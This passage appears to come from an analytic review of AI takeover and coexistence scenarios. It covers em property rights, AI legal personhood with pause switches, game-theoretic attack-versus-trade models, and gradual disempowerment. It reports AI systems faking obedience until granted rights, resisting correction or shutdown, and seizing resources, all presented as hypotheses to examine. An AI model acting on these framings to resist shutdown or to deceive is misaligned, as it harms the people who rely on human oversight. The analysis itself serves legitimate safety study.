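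Assadi replies that most of the obvious ways to divide the world don't lead to war, and very few lead to extermination. Future alliances might combine some humans with some machines, or set one group of machines against another. He thinks denying machines rights is the surest way to unite them against humans, and points to slave revolts such as the one in Haiti, whose ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Hanson agrees that machines should borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. Both may be right, but sharing institutions with a stronger group hasn't always protected a weaker one.

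### The Cherokee and the Indian princes

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and settled farms in and around Georgia. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia took the land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson didn't stop it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

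Assadi blames this on racist ideology and on the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that it was also bad policy, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers, which made later wars worse. He is an advocate rather than a historian, and even if he is right about those effects, his argument depends on the seizures also causing panic among other American owners and disrupting investment. Neither happened in the rest of the country, and the settlers who took Cherokee farms mostly kept them. The Cherokee lost nearly everything even though they had adopted much of the stronger side's law and had won in its highest court.

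The Indian princes did much better under British rule. The East India Company annexed several kingdoms in the 1840s and 1850s, and anger at the annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Britain then promised to leave the remaining princes alone. They went on ruling about two-fifths of the subcontinent until independence, and one of them, the Nizam of Hyderabad, was among the richest men in the world. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

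This case supports Hanson, since robbing some rulers did alarm others. But many of the people it alarmed had weapons, and the princes who survived were useful allies who governed large areas cheaply.

At first, humans would resemble the princes, because they would own nearly all the land, command the armies and keep the power stations running. After full automation they would be more like the Cherokee, a weak and easily recognised group with property that someone stronger might want. Assadi thinks humans would be in most danger if a separate and much more powerful society of machines suddenly confronted them, as the British confronted the people of Tasmania. He expects AI to develop gradually inside human companies and legal systems, which would be safer.

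The risk also depends on how badly the stronger side wants what the weaker side has. Settlers wanted Cherokee land for cotton, and prospectors had found gold there. Hanson's main scenario involves brain emulations, or "ems", which are working computer copies of particular human brains. He expects them to live in a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to retired humans. He says they could easily buy that land but wouldn't care enough to do so. That would make humans much safer, but this is a claim about what machines want, and his argument was supposed to work without such claims.

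### How owners could lose without a robbery

India's princes lost their position through politics. After independence in 1947 they handed their states to the new government in return for yearly payments. In 1971 the government amended the constitution and stopped paying.

Machines could take human property in similar ways. If they could vote, they might tax idle wealth. A holding that loses 5% of its value every year halves in about 14 years and falls to less than a tenth after 50. Inflation could wipe out savings, as it did in Germany in 1923. Humans might also sign contracts they didn't understand, or trust advisers who cheated them. None of this would much alarm machines that live on what they earn, and a tax on idle land could even benefit them. Only machines living on savings would have a strong reason to object.

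Fast growth is the best answer to this worry. If the economy doubled every month, a 5% yearly tax would hardly matter, and a tiny share of an enormous economy could still pay for a comfortable life. Barnett thinks that even a less than ideal deal could leave people better off than if nobody had built AI. But producing food and clean water takes land and energy, and if machines bid up the price of both, people could have far more money than today and still be unable to afford food.

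### The 2016 debate

Even a very small yearly risk becomes large over enough years. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, used this point against Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. He noted on Econlib (2016) that ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, the chance in one human year would be around 40%.

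That figure requires about 100 generations in a year. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so a human year would contain about 33 generations of 30 years each. The chance would then be about 15% in one year, and would still pass 50% within five. Caplan also assumes that the risk never falls, though a rule that has lasted for 30 generations may be safer than a new one. Even so, property rights would have to survive 80,000 years of em history to protect someone for an 80-year human lifetime, far longer than any human legal system has lasted.

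Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which was quite different from telling people not to worry. He thought the age of ems might last only a year or two, and said he could predict little about what came after.

The two men debated at the Soho Forum in New York on October 17, 2016. The resolution was "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" (Soho Forum, 2023). Hanson argued for it and Caplan against. They disagreed about what "dominate" meant. Caplan had already argued that workers don't dominate a company's shareholders just because they do all the work. On this view, humans who owned the em economy would be in charge of it.

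The newspaper columnist Lenore Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, described Caplan and Hanson's debate about what ems would be like. Caplan said that people had bred friendly dogs from wolves, and would likewise copy only docile workers. Hanson thought companies would want the most brilliant workers, who might also be ruthless. In an audience poll, equal numbers of people switched to each side.

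Two days later, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had eventually admitted to seeing a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented underneath that he had meant "at most" 30%, and wasn't sure what he had said. So the figure is an upper limit, given aloud in a debate, and it applies only if somebody creates ems. It isn't an estimate for AI systems like ChatGPT. One of Hanson's reasons for hope was that ems would remember human lives and might still have human friends, which wouldn't be true of other AI systems.

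Caplan wrote on Econlib that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind. He was willing to believe in a 1% chance that ems would appear within a century. He gave the 40% figure to show that Hanson's scenario was more dangerous than Hanson had made it sound, not to predict that it would happen.

Hanson thought that the main long-run danger to humans was a war or revolution among the ems. He hoped that retired ems, who would run more slowly and face the same danger, would help humans keep the peace. But if they failed, humans could die in a war between machines even if every machine respected human property.

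### Legal personhood with an off switch

Hanson and Assadi want to bring AI systems into the legal system before they are strong enough to ignore it. Some people in AI safety, including Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, disagree because they fear that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one.

Alexander and Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that the law could give AI systems rights and still let people switch them off. They distinguish a kill switch, which destroys a system by deleting it, from an off switch, which pauses the system and saves its data so that someone can restart it where it stopped. American courts already let governments quarantine people who might spread a disease, provided that officials follow fair procedures. A court could treat a pause the same way, even if an AI system had a right to go on existing.

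Under their plan, a trusted AI without legal rights would monitor the AI systems that had rights and pause any that showed signs of danger. Those systems would also have to report their own dangerous tendencies. A board of humans and AI systems would review each case, and an agent chosen in advance would speak for the paused system. The government would have to justify the pause again at regular intervals, because an endless pause is the same as deletion.

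Alexander and Simon say that today's language models don't qualify for these rights, and they don't recommend building systems that would. To qualify, a system would probably have to reason, keep a stable identity, keep its promises and act morally, and perhaps have feelings.

Sekatskaya goes further in *Against Coercion* (2026). She thinks the main reason a superintelligent AI would take over is that humans can turn it off. She would therefore make deleting an AI system a crime, and let each system own its data and the computing power it needs. She also objects to changing a system's values without its consent, while Alexander and Simon would sometimes allow compulsory retraining. Humans would extend these rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted. AI systems would police each other, because a takeover by one would threaten the rest. She doesn't claim that these measures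 would guarantee peace.

A system planning a takeover would behave well until it was granted rights, and Sekatskaya argues that current systems already fake obedience. She replies that a system that no longer fears deletion has less reason to fake anything. That may be true of a system that aims only to survive, but not of one that aims to take everything. Her argument also relies partly on machines needing humans to run power grids and supply chains, and full automation would end that need.

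Alexander and Simon's plan has a different weakness. They accept that safety researchers worry less about getting legal permission to switch a system off than about whether the system will allow it. They think a system would be more willing to accept a pause if the law guaranteed that someone would restart it. But the system would have to trust humans to keep that promise, which is another commitment problem, with humans as the side that might break the deal. The plan also leaves out the systems that worry people most, those that nobody can align. These systems probably wouldn't qualify for rights, and Alexander and Simon expect them to resist being switched off anyway.

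## Whether trade would make peace worth more than war

Fearon's model explains why both sides can prefer a deal to a war, but a deal is no use to a side that expects the other to break it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that ordinary trade could solve this problem. If humans and AI systems could trade for long enough, each side would lose more by destroying the other than it could gain by robbing it. They therefore propose giving AI systems the private law rights that companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

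### The game without trade

Today an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If a system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to switch the old one off, and police and courts would support the company. A system that could plan ahead would expect this.

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Human attacks include switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side tries to make the effects of its attack permanent, because an opponent that recovers will probably strike back.

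| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| **AI side attacks** | 1,000 each | AI side 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI side ignores humans** | AI side 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans.

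The two sides therefore end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Fearon's gunslingers. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, since a side that stopped attacking while the other continued would go from 1,000 to nothing.

Salib and Goldstein made these numbers up, and they accept that other games might fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems will face a prisoner's dilemma. If a surprise attack wrecked so many chip factories that the attacker's payoff fell to 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent.

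The game also treats humanity as one player, although a single company might decide whether to replace a faulty system. The company would get all the benefit of replacing it, while everyone would share the danger if the system fought back. The company might therefore take a risk that most people would refuse.

### A right not to be deleted

Threatening to punish AI systems for violence wouldn't help much in this game, because they already expect humans to switch them off. A law against deleting them sounds more promising, and it would still let companies make a system work for them all day.

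Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law, humans who exploit an obedient AI get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. Neither side attacks, because the AI now prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000 to it, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

This peace is easily upset. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but humans now have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. No division gives both sides enough, so the right can't keep the peace, however large a share it gives the AI.

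It also has the strange side effect that humans would be safe only as long as they went on exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them.

The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it, so they would be tempted to repeal the law, especially if they expected the AI to get stronger. An AI that expected repeal would face the same incentives as if it had never had the right.

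The two sides could try signing a contract not to fight, but it might be unenforceable after a war. If one side broke the contract and won, the courts and anyone who could sue might no longer exist.

### Why small deals could do more

Courts can enforce small contracts. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If the deal goes through, the seller has 3 instead of 1, and the buyer gains 3. Without a court, the buyer could take delivery and refuse to pay, or the seller could take the money and deliver nothing, so they might not trade. If a court will enforce the contract, neither of them gains by cheating.

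Deals between humans and AI systems could be just as ordinary. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for a week's use of somebody's computers for its own goals. Today its owner could forbid the deal or take the computer time, and the customer could refuse to provide it. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue, because otherwise a customer could threaten to damage it unless it accepted bad terms.

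Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AI systems every right that people have. They think giving AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep secrets, would make humans less safe, because the systems could use these rights to become much stronger without anyone noticing.

Trade also gives AI systems something to lose, so fines could deter them. Salib and Goldstein would make the fines for gathering dangerous power much larger than the immediate harm, because gathering it might do no visible damage until it was too late to respond.

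In their model, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, and each round of trade is worth 3 to each side. A side can attack only once but can keep trading, and after 1,667 rounds trade has brought each side 5,001.

### How much the future has to matter

The 1,667 rounds are less reassuring than they look because the model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give back everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker would keep those earnings. After 1,667 rounds, it would still be choosing between 5,000 now and the value of future trade, so a long history of trade doesn't protect either side unless both expect trade to continue.

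People usually value future gains less than present ones, which economists call discounting. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds were needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of rounds would make peace worth more than war.

Suppose a gain that comes one round later is worth only a fraction *d* of the same gain today. Endless trade is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). Peace is worth more than a surprise attack only if this total exceeds 5,000, which requires *d* to be above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000.

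Even a perfectly patient AI would have to discount the future if trade might end, for example because humans took away its rights or a newer system replaced it. In this example, peace is worth more than a surprise attack only if the chance of trade ending is below 0.06% per round. If there is one round a day, the risk must stay below about 20% a year, which seems achievable, but with one round a year it must stay below 0.06% a year, and few human institutions are that reliable.

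These exact figures matter less than how much trade brings in compared with what an attacker could seize. If each year of trade were worth 5% of what an attacker could seize, peace would require only a yearly *d* above 0.95.

Trade would also be less likely to keep the peace if both sides knew when it would end. In the last round, an attack would be worth far more than one more deal, so each side would expect the other to attack. Each would then want to attack one round earlier, and by the same reasoning one round before that, back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume no known last round. A confident forecast that machines will do every human job by 2045 would come close to giving both sides an end date.

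The model also overstates the advantage of peace because it treats the gains from victory as fixed. An AI side that won a war would have the captured computers and power stations and could build more, so its wealth would keep growing too. Trade protects humans only if they add more to the AI side's wealth than it could get by using their resources itself.

### Mutual attack remains an equilibrium

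Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack is still a Nash equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

How much each side has to trust the other depends on what trade is worth. The table uses Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for the other outcomes.

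| Value of lasting trade to each side | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 7,500 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

When trade is barely worth more than an attack, a tiny doubt is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose peace because it is worth far more to them. Their argument is convincing near the bottom of the table but not at the top.

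Salib and Goldstein also think the law could help by showing AI systems what humans intend. If humans granted rights while AI systems were still too weak to demand them, they would be giving up work they could have had for free, which would make their good intentions more believable. Salib and Goldstein don't think granting rights too early would be very dangerous, because people would quickly override them if AI systems did something frightening. But an AI system could read the same argument and conclude that its rights would disappear after the first bad incident, even if another system had caused it.

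There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other for centuries. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict.

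The link between trade and peace is far from perfect, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The evidence also comes from people who had roughly similar abilities and went on needing one another. Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, because these "may simply not need anything from humans". Their argument covers a wide range of weaker systems, which they think could include some much more capable than people, because human work might still be worth buying.

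### What comparative advantage guarantees

A machine might hire people even if it were better than them at everything. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, which a producer has when it gives up less than the other side would to make something.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Somebody also has to repair the racks of computers it runs on. Suppose an hour of work produces the following:

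| | Primes found | Racks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better than the human at both repairing racks and finding primes. But in the time it takes to repair a rack, the AI could find 100 primes, while a human who does the repair gives up only half a prime. If the AI trades something for each repair that takes it as much computing as 20 primes, such as a small part of a vaccine design, it comes out 80 primes ahead. The human gets far more than half a prime's worth, so both gain. If the AI gets better at finding primes, it has even more reason to hire help.

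This shows that both sides gain from trade, but not how much each gains. Any price between half a prime and 100 primes leaves both better off. If billions of people competed to repair a few thousand racks, the price would fall towards half a prime, and a worker could starve even though every deal benefited both sides.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one or a wage above some minimum. It uses the example of horses, which people still keep for fun, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that humans could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while wages collapsed and most of the gains went to the owners of capital.

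The example also assumes that people don't use up anything the AI wants. Suppose feeding and housing a worker for an hour takes as much energy as running the AI for that hour. With that energy, the AI could repair ten racks itself, while the worker repairs two. If energy limits the AI's work, it does better by taking the worker's share.

Salib and Goldstein accept this. They say an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But making and running chips takes a great deal of energy, so over a few decades a shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of energy as the AI built more factories.

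### The dispute over Smith's argument

The economics writer Noah Smith is the best-known optimist on this question. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argued that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI became better than humans at every task. The amount of AI would still be limited, so people would use it for the most valuable jobs and leave the rest to humans. IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes him as calling this outcome "possible — perhaps even likely".

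Many readers thought he was promising that it would happen. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he complained that they had missed the qualifications in the second half. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes the most important one, which is that if people or machines can turn energy into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI.

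That exception is very large, because companies already get more computing by building more data centres and power stations. In a reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that he is too impressed by the mathematics. Like most economic models, comparative advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that can fail in a world very different from the one it was made for.

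Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in a 2024 essay arguing that superintelligences "will not spare Earth a little sunlight". The theory of comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land.

In the economist David Ricardo's original example, Portugal is better than England at making both wine and cloth, yet still gains by buying English cloth. The example doesn't rule out that Portugal would gain even more by owning England's fields and putting Portuguese workers in them, though in real life the English army would have made taking those fields expensive.

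Yudkowsky is right about what the theory leaves out, but that doesn't show that an attack would be worthwhile, because war also brings losses. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on those losses as well as on trade. Whether peace is worth more than war depends on what humans add to production, what they use up and how much harm they could do in a fight.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni puts these quantities into one model and asks when a peaceful bargain would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a different question from whether peace is better than war, because a bargain could fail his test by leaving humans in poverty, without war or extinction.

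He sets the total resources in the world at 1 and gives humans a share *x*. Three other numbers decide whether trade can work:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, or how productive it is without human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need humans at all.
- x̄ (x-bar) is the share of resources that keeps human work and institutions going.
- *s* is how productive AI makes the resources that humans hold, with 1 as the level before AI.

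Before AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes those resources s times as productive, humans can live as well as before on a share of 1/s. For example, if the resources become ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all. If it took everything and worked alone, its output would be θ. If it leaves humans a share *x* and gets their full help, its output is 1 − x. Sharing pays only if 1 − x is larger than θ, so the AI will give up less than 1 − θ. Humans need more than 1/s to be better off than before, and at least x̄ to keep working. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if:

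θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s)

Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers. If *s* is 10 and x̄ is 0.2, humans need 10% of resources to match their old standard of living and 20% to keep working. The larger number is 0.2, so trade stops protecting humans when θ reaches 0.8.

| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on what the AI would give up | Shares that benefit both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | From 20% to just under 50% |
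| 0.7 | 30% | From 20% to just under 30% |
| 0.85 | 15% | None |

In the last row, 15% would still let humans live better than they did before AI. But it wouldn't be enough to keep them working, so the AI would get nothing in return.

The formula doesn't include the AI's capability because a more capable AI gets more out of human help but also produces more alone, and the two effects cancel. A brilliant system would have good reason to pay people if it still needed them for half its output, but even a much less capable one would have none if it could run its own mines, factories and power stations. Mathematics and coding tests are therefore a poor guide to how long trade would protect people. Today's AI systems depend on humans for all their hardware and electricity, which puts θ close to zero.

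Comparative advantage guarantees very little in this model. If humans can add anything at all to the AI's output, θ is below 1. But if they add only 1%, the AI won't give them more than 1% of resources, and in the example they need 20%.

Mohseni compares this with partnerships in nature. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, which were once separate organisms and now supply the cells with energy. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

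Even when a good deal exists, humans might not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get by refusing, if that was more. In the example, 20% is twice the 10% of resources that humans need to live as well as before. But if people could keep working on 5%, and would lose something by refusing a deal, they could end up worse off than before AI even though the AI depended on them completely.

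Competition could raise or lower what people gain from trading with AI. Several AI systems bidding for human help would push up its price, though never above what the help was worth to them. But if several groups of people could supply the same thing, an AI could make them compete until each was no better off than without a deal. A few people who jointly controlled the world's chip factories might therefore do very well for a long time while everyone else did badly.

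The model assumes that human work stops below a fixed share, but it would probably decline gradually as people got poorer, and nobody knows how to measure θ for the whole economy. The figure of 0.8 is therefore only an illustration, and governments couldn't use it as a warning level. Whatever the exact number, trade gives an AI that doesn't care about people a reason to pay them only for what they add.

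### What the power to impose costs adds

Humans have leverage if they can withhold something the AI needs or impose losses on it for refusing a deal. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for the loss humans could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output. The AI would then give up anything below 1 − θ + γ to reach a deal.

In the table, an AI with θ at 0.85 would give up less than 15%, which was too little for a deal. If humans could also destroy a tenth of its output, the limit would rise to 25%, and a deal would be possible again. Mohseni doesn't call this a partnership, because the AI would do better if humans weren't there. The AI would be giving up part of its output to keep humans from doing damage.

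A threat of sabotage has to grow with the AI's output to keep deterring it. Losing 10 units to sabotage is serious for an AI that produces 100, but minor for one that produces 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a threat that might remain effective. Humans could build a "dead hand", named after a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. In an emergency, it would cripple the production of advanced chips. They think this would hurt AI systems badly but humans only moderately, because people can do most of their computing on ordinary chips. Even an off switch that might not work would help, since the AI side would have to allow for the chance that it would.

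The dead hand would give humans much less leverage if AI systems had stockpiled chips or built secret factories. It would be an obvious first target in a war, and a false alarm could cripple a large part of the economy. Giving humans more leverage therefore doesn't always make peace more likely.

Mohseni recommends that humans bargain early for lasting protections, because the AI will be able to demand better terms as it grows stronger. That is sensible, but an early promise protects humans only if something still makes the AI keep it after they have lost their leverage. He makes the same point about relying on law, as Hanson's retirees would have to. Someone has to enforce the law, and if the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on that AI's goals.

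### Barnett's counterargument

Barnett argues that machines would have less reason to harm humans as humans became weaker. The argument also applies to an AI that no longer needs humans. If such an AI has nothing to fear from people and doesn't want anything they own, it can leave them alone.

Mohseni accepts this for an AI with limited wants and for people who only want to live comfortably. But he points out that people may also value being able to correct the AI, and an AI with a goal has some reason to resist correction. The AI could also make people poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy.

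His more pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that an AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to it relative to its value to humans. Unlike an AI that only wants to run one hospital well, the prime-hunting AI fits this assumption, because there are infinitely many primes and a more capable system finds more of them with each chip.

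If the assumption is true, an AI that doesn't need or fear humans will leave them enough only if it cares about them a great deal. Mohseni measures how much it cares by the weight it puts on human welfare compared with its own goal. With *s* at 10, the minimum weight is about 14% when the AI's capability is 1, 61% when it is 10 and 94% when it is 100. These percentages depend on the units he chose, so only the upward trend is meaningful. The required weight can level off below 100% if the AI's wants are limited, or if it makes human resources more productive as fast as its own capability grows.

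Omohundro's argument about the chess robot supports part of the assumption, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. The argument doesn't show that AI systems will have open-ended goals, or that their demand for resources will grow faster than people's needs shrink. Mohseni admits the assumption could be false.

Barnett's argument is most convincing as a reason to doubt that there would be a war, because a machine has little reason to fight people who can't threaten it. But a machine might want land that harmless people own, and their weakness would make the land easy to take, by force or by some legal route. So Barnett's conclusion also depends on what AI systems want, which trade can't determine.

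Even AI systems that cared about humans might not stay in charge. Mohseni supposes that some AI systems leave humans a share of their resources, others keep everything, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If the generous systems give humans 20%, the selfish ones will spread faster unless penalties take at least 20% of their resources on average. Inspectors who caught half of the selfish systems would have to take at least 40% of what each caught system had. If the inspectors were AI systems too, they would get worse at catching selfish systems as selfishness spread among them.

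## How humans could lose power or die without a war

Trade and law might give AI systems a reason not to attack people, but humans could also lose control without being attacked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen step by step as AI systems take over human roles in work, government and culture. Companies, governments and consumers would make ordinary decisions to replace people with machines that are cheaper or better. Humans could lose control this way without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it.

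### Why institutions serve people now

People have some deliberate control over institutions through voting, strikes and boycotts. Institutions also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than votes and boycotts do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

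Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Much of that money comes from wages, so companies have to make things that workers want. If machines did most of the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to please them.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that killed its followers would usually die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AI systems wrote and spread most of the world's arguments, songs and news, a deadly ideology could outlast its human believers.

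Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that insisted on human managers might lose to faster rivals, and a country with a human army might fall behind its neighbours. Students might also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would leave employers with fewer capable people to hire.

When people lose power in one area, they can lose it faster in others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and make more profit. Even a good remedy for one loss can cause another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

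In the milder outcome, people live well but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than ever even though they have little power over the countries they live in. In the worse outcome, machines price people out of land, energy and food.

### From lost wages to lost power

Modern governments get most of their revenue from taxes on work and on what people buy. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) warn that AI capable of nearly all valuable work could gradually erode both sources of revenue.

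Citizens could lose power even while their government gets richer. To use invented numbers, suppose a government gets 80% of its money from workers and shoppers and 20% from companies. A long general strike would bankrupt it. Twenty years later, AI companies earn most of the income and the proportions have reversed. The same strike now threatens only a fifth of the government's revenue, and machines keep the power stations running. The government has less to lose by ignoring the strikers and less to gain by educating their children. It also has a new reason to keep AI companies happy, since they could move abroad.

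Political scientists have studied a similar problem in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil pays for free health care and many government jobs, but citizens can't vote their rulers out. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most Venezuelans, Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty, but it is wrong about the Saudis and Omanis. Norway also has a lot of oil and is a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found the oil. So governments that don't need their citizens' taxes can still treat them well, and strong institutions may survive the change.

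Citizens who can't threaten the government's income can still protest. Until now, every government has needed human police and soldiers to stop protests, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government with armed drones would be less likely to face such a refusal. AI could also help the police watch everyone and stop protests before they begin. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions a formal model in which more automation makes repression more worthwhile, and vice versa.

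Elections might continue through all of this. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, and other AI systems would write the laws and carry them out. Voters could still replace the politicians, but this might change very little.

### How people could die with nobody intending it

People can lose power and stay alive, so extinction needs a further step. In Critch and Russell's story about automated companies, this step comes when the companies no longer depend on humans for anything. Mining, construction, electricity, freight and very flexible factories would be enough, because they could supply one another without human workers or customers.

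At first, people benefit because goods get cheaper and workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs. By the time the companies become harmful, people can't live without them. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that live on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest food from anywhere else, and end up guarding the tree.

No single company or country could easily stop the damage. A company that polluted less would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that shut down its automated industry would go hungry while its neighbours carried on. Automated systems have already caused unintended harm on a smaller scale. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage afterwards, but they could not undo environmental damage such as a dried-up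 river.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a similar story with more detail about the deaths. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort omnicides by who intended the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. In the story where nobody intended it, people make friends with their household robots, and many countries give robots legal rights. Robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon do most of the work and buying, and they outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing crops. Food runs short, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

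The dates look far too early, and the story leaves out some obvious ways to prevent the famine. When farmland becomes scarce, food prices rise, and farming becomes profitable again as long as hungry people have money. Governments can also ban solar panels on good farmland. People would therefore have to lose both their incomes and their political power, through gradual disempowerment, before a worldwide famine could happen.

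The deaths would also be unintended only in the narrow sense that starving people was never the goal. The owners of the solar panels would be able to see that people were starving.

### How a slow loss differs from a robot war

| | Robot war | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning signs** | Perhaps none before the first attack | Many, but each looks harmless |
| **Speed** | Days to years | Years to decades |
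| **Who is responsible** | The attackers, and perhaps their makers | Millions of people making reasonable choices |
| **Can people resist?** | Yes, if the sides are fairly equal | Easily at first, but hardly at all by the end |
| **What helps** | Testing AI systems, off switches, deterrence, deals | Rules on tax, ownership and elections, and limits on what people hand over to AI |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several warning signs to measure, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. But these measures can also rise because of changes that benefit people. For example, if software takes over reading X-rays because it misses fewer tumours, AI's share of medical decisions goes up and patients are better off.

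If people lose power gradually, they have more time to notice a mistake and correct it, and they can resist by voting or passing laws instead of fighting. But they have no enemy to defeat and no obvious moment to start resisting. Stopping the machines also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems, with no single defining event. The usual safety tests would miss much of this problem, because testing one system can't reveal the fault if every system is working as intended. The paper concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to come later, by controlling how AI spreads through society and making sure that people's basic needs are met.

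### Which protections still work

Peace treaties don't help when nobody is attacking. Trade wouldn't help much either, because under Mohseni's condition it protects people only while AI needs their help, and gradual disempowerment removes that need. An off switch can stop one dangerous system, but people couldn't use it to prevent a famine, because shutting down all the machines that grow and deliver food would cause one.

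Property helps people who have enough of it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots have legal rights and jobs, much as some advocates of AI rights would like, and nobody has to steal from people for them to starve. Laws against theft don't protect them because they have nothing left to sell.

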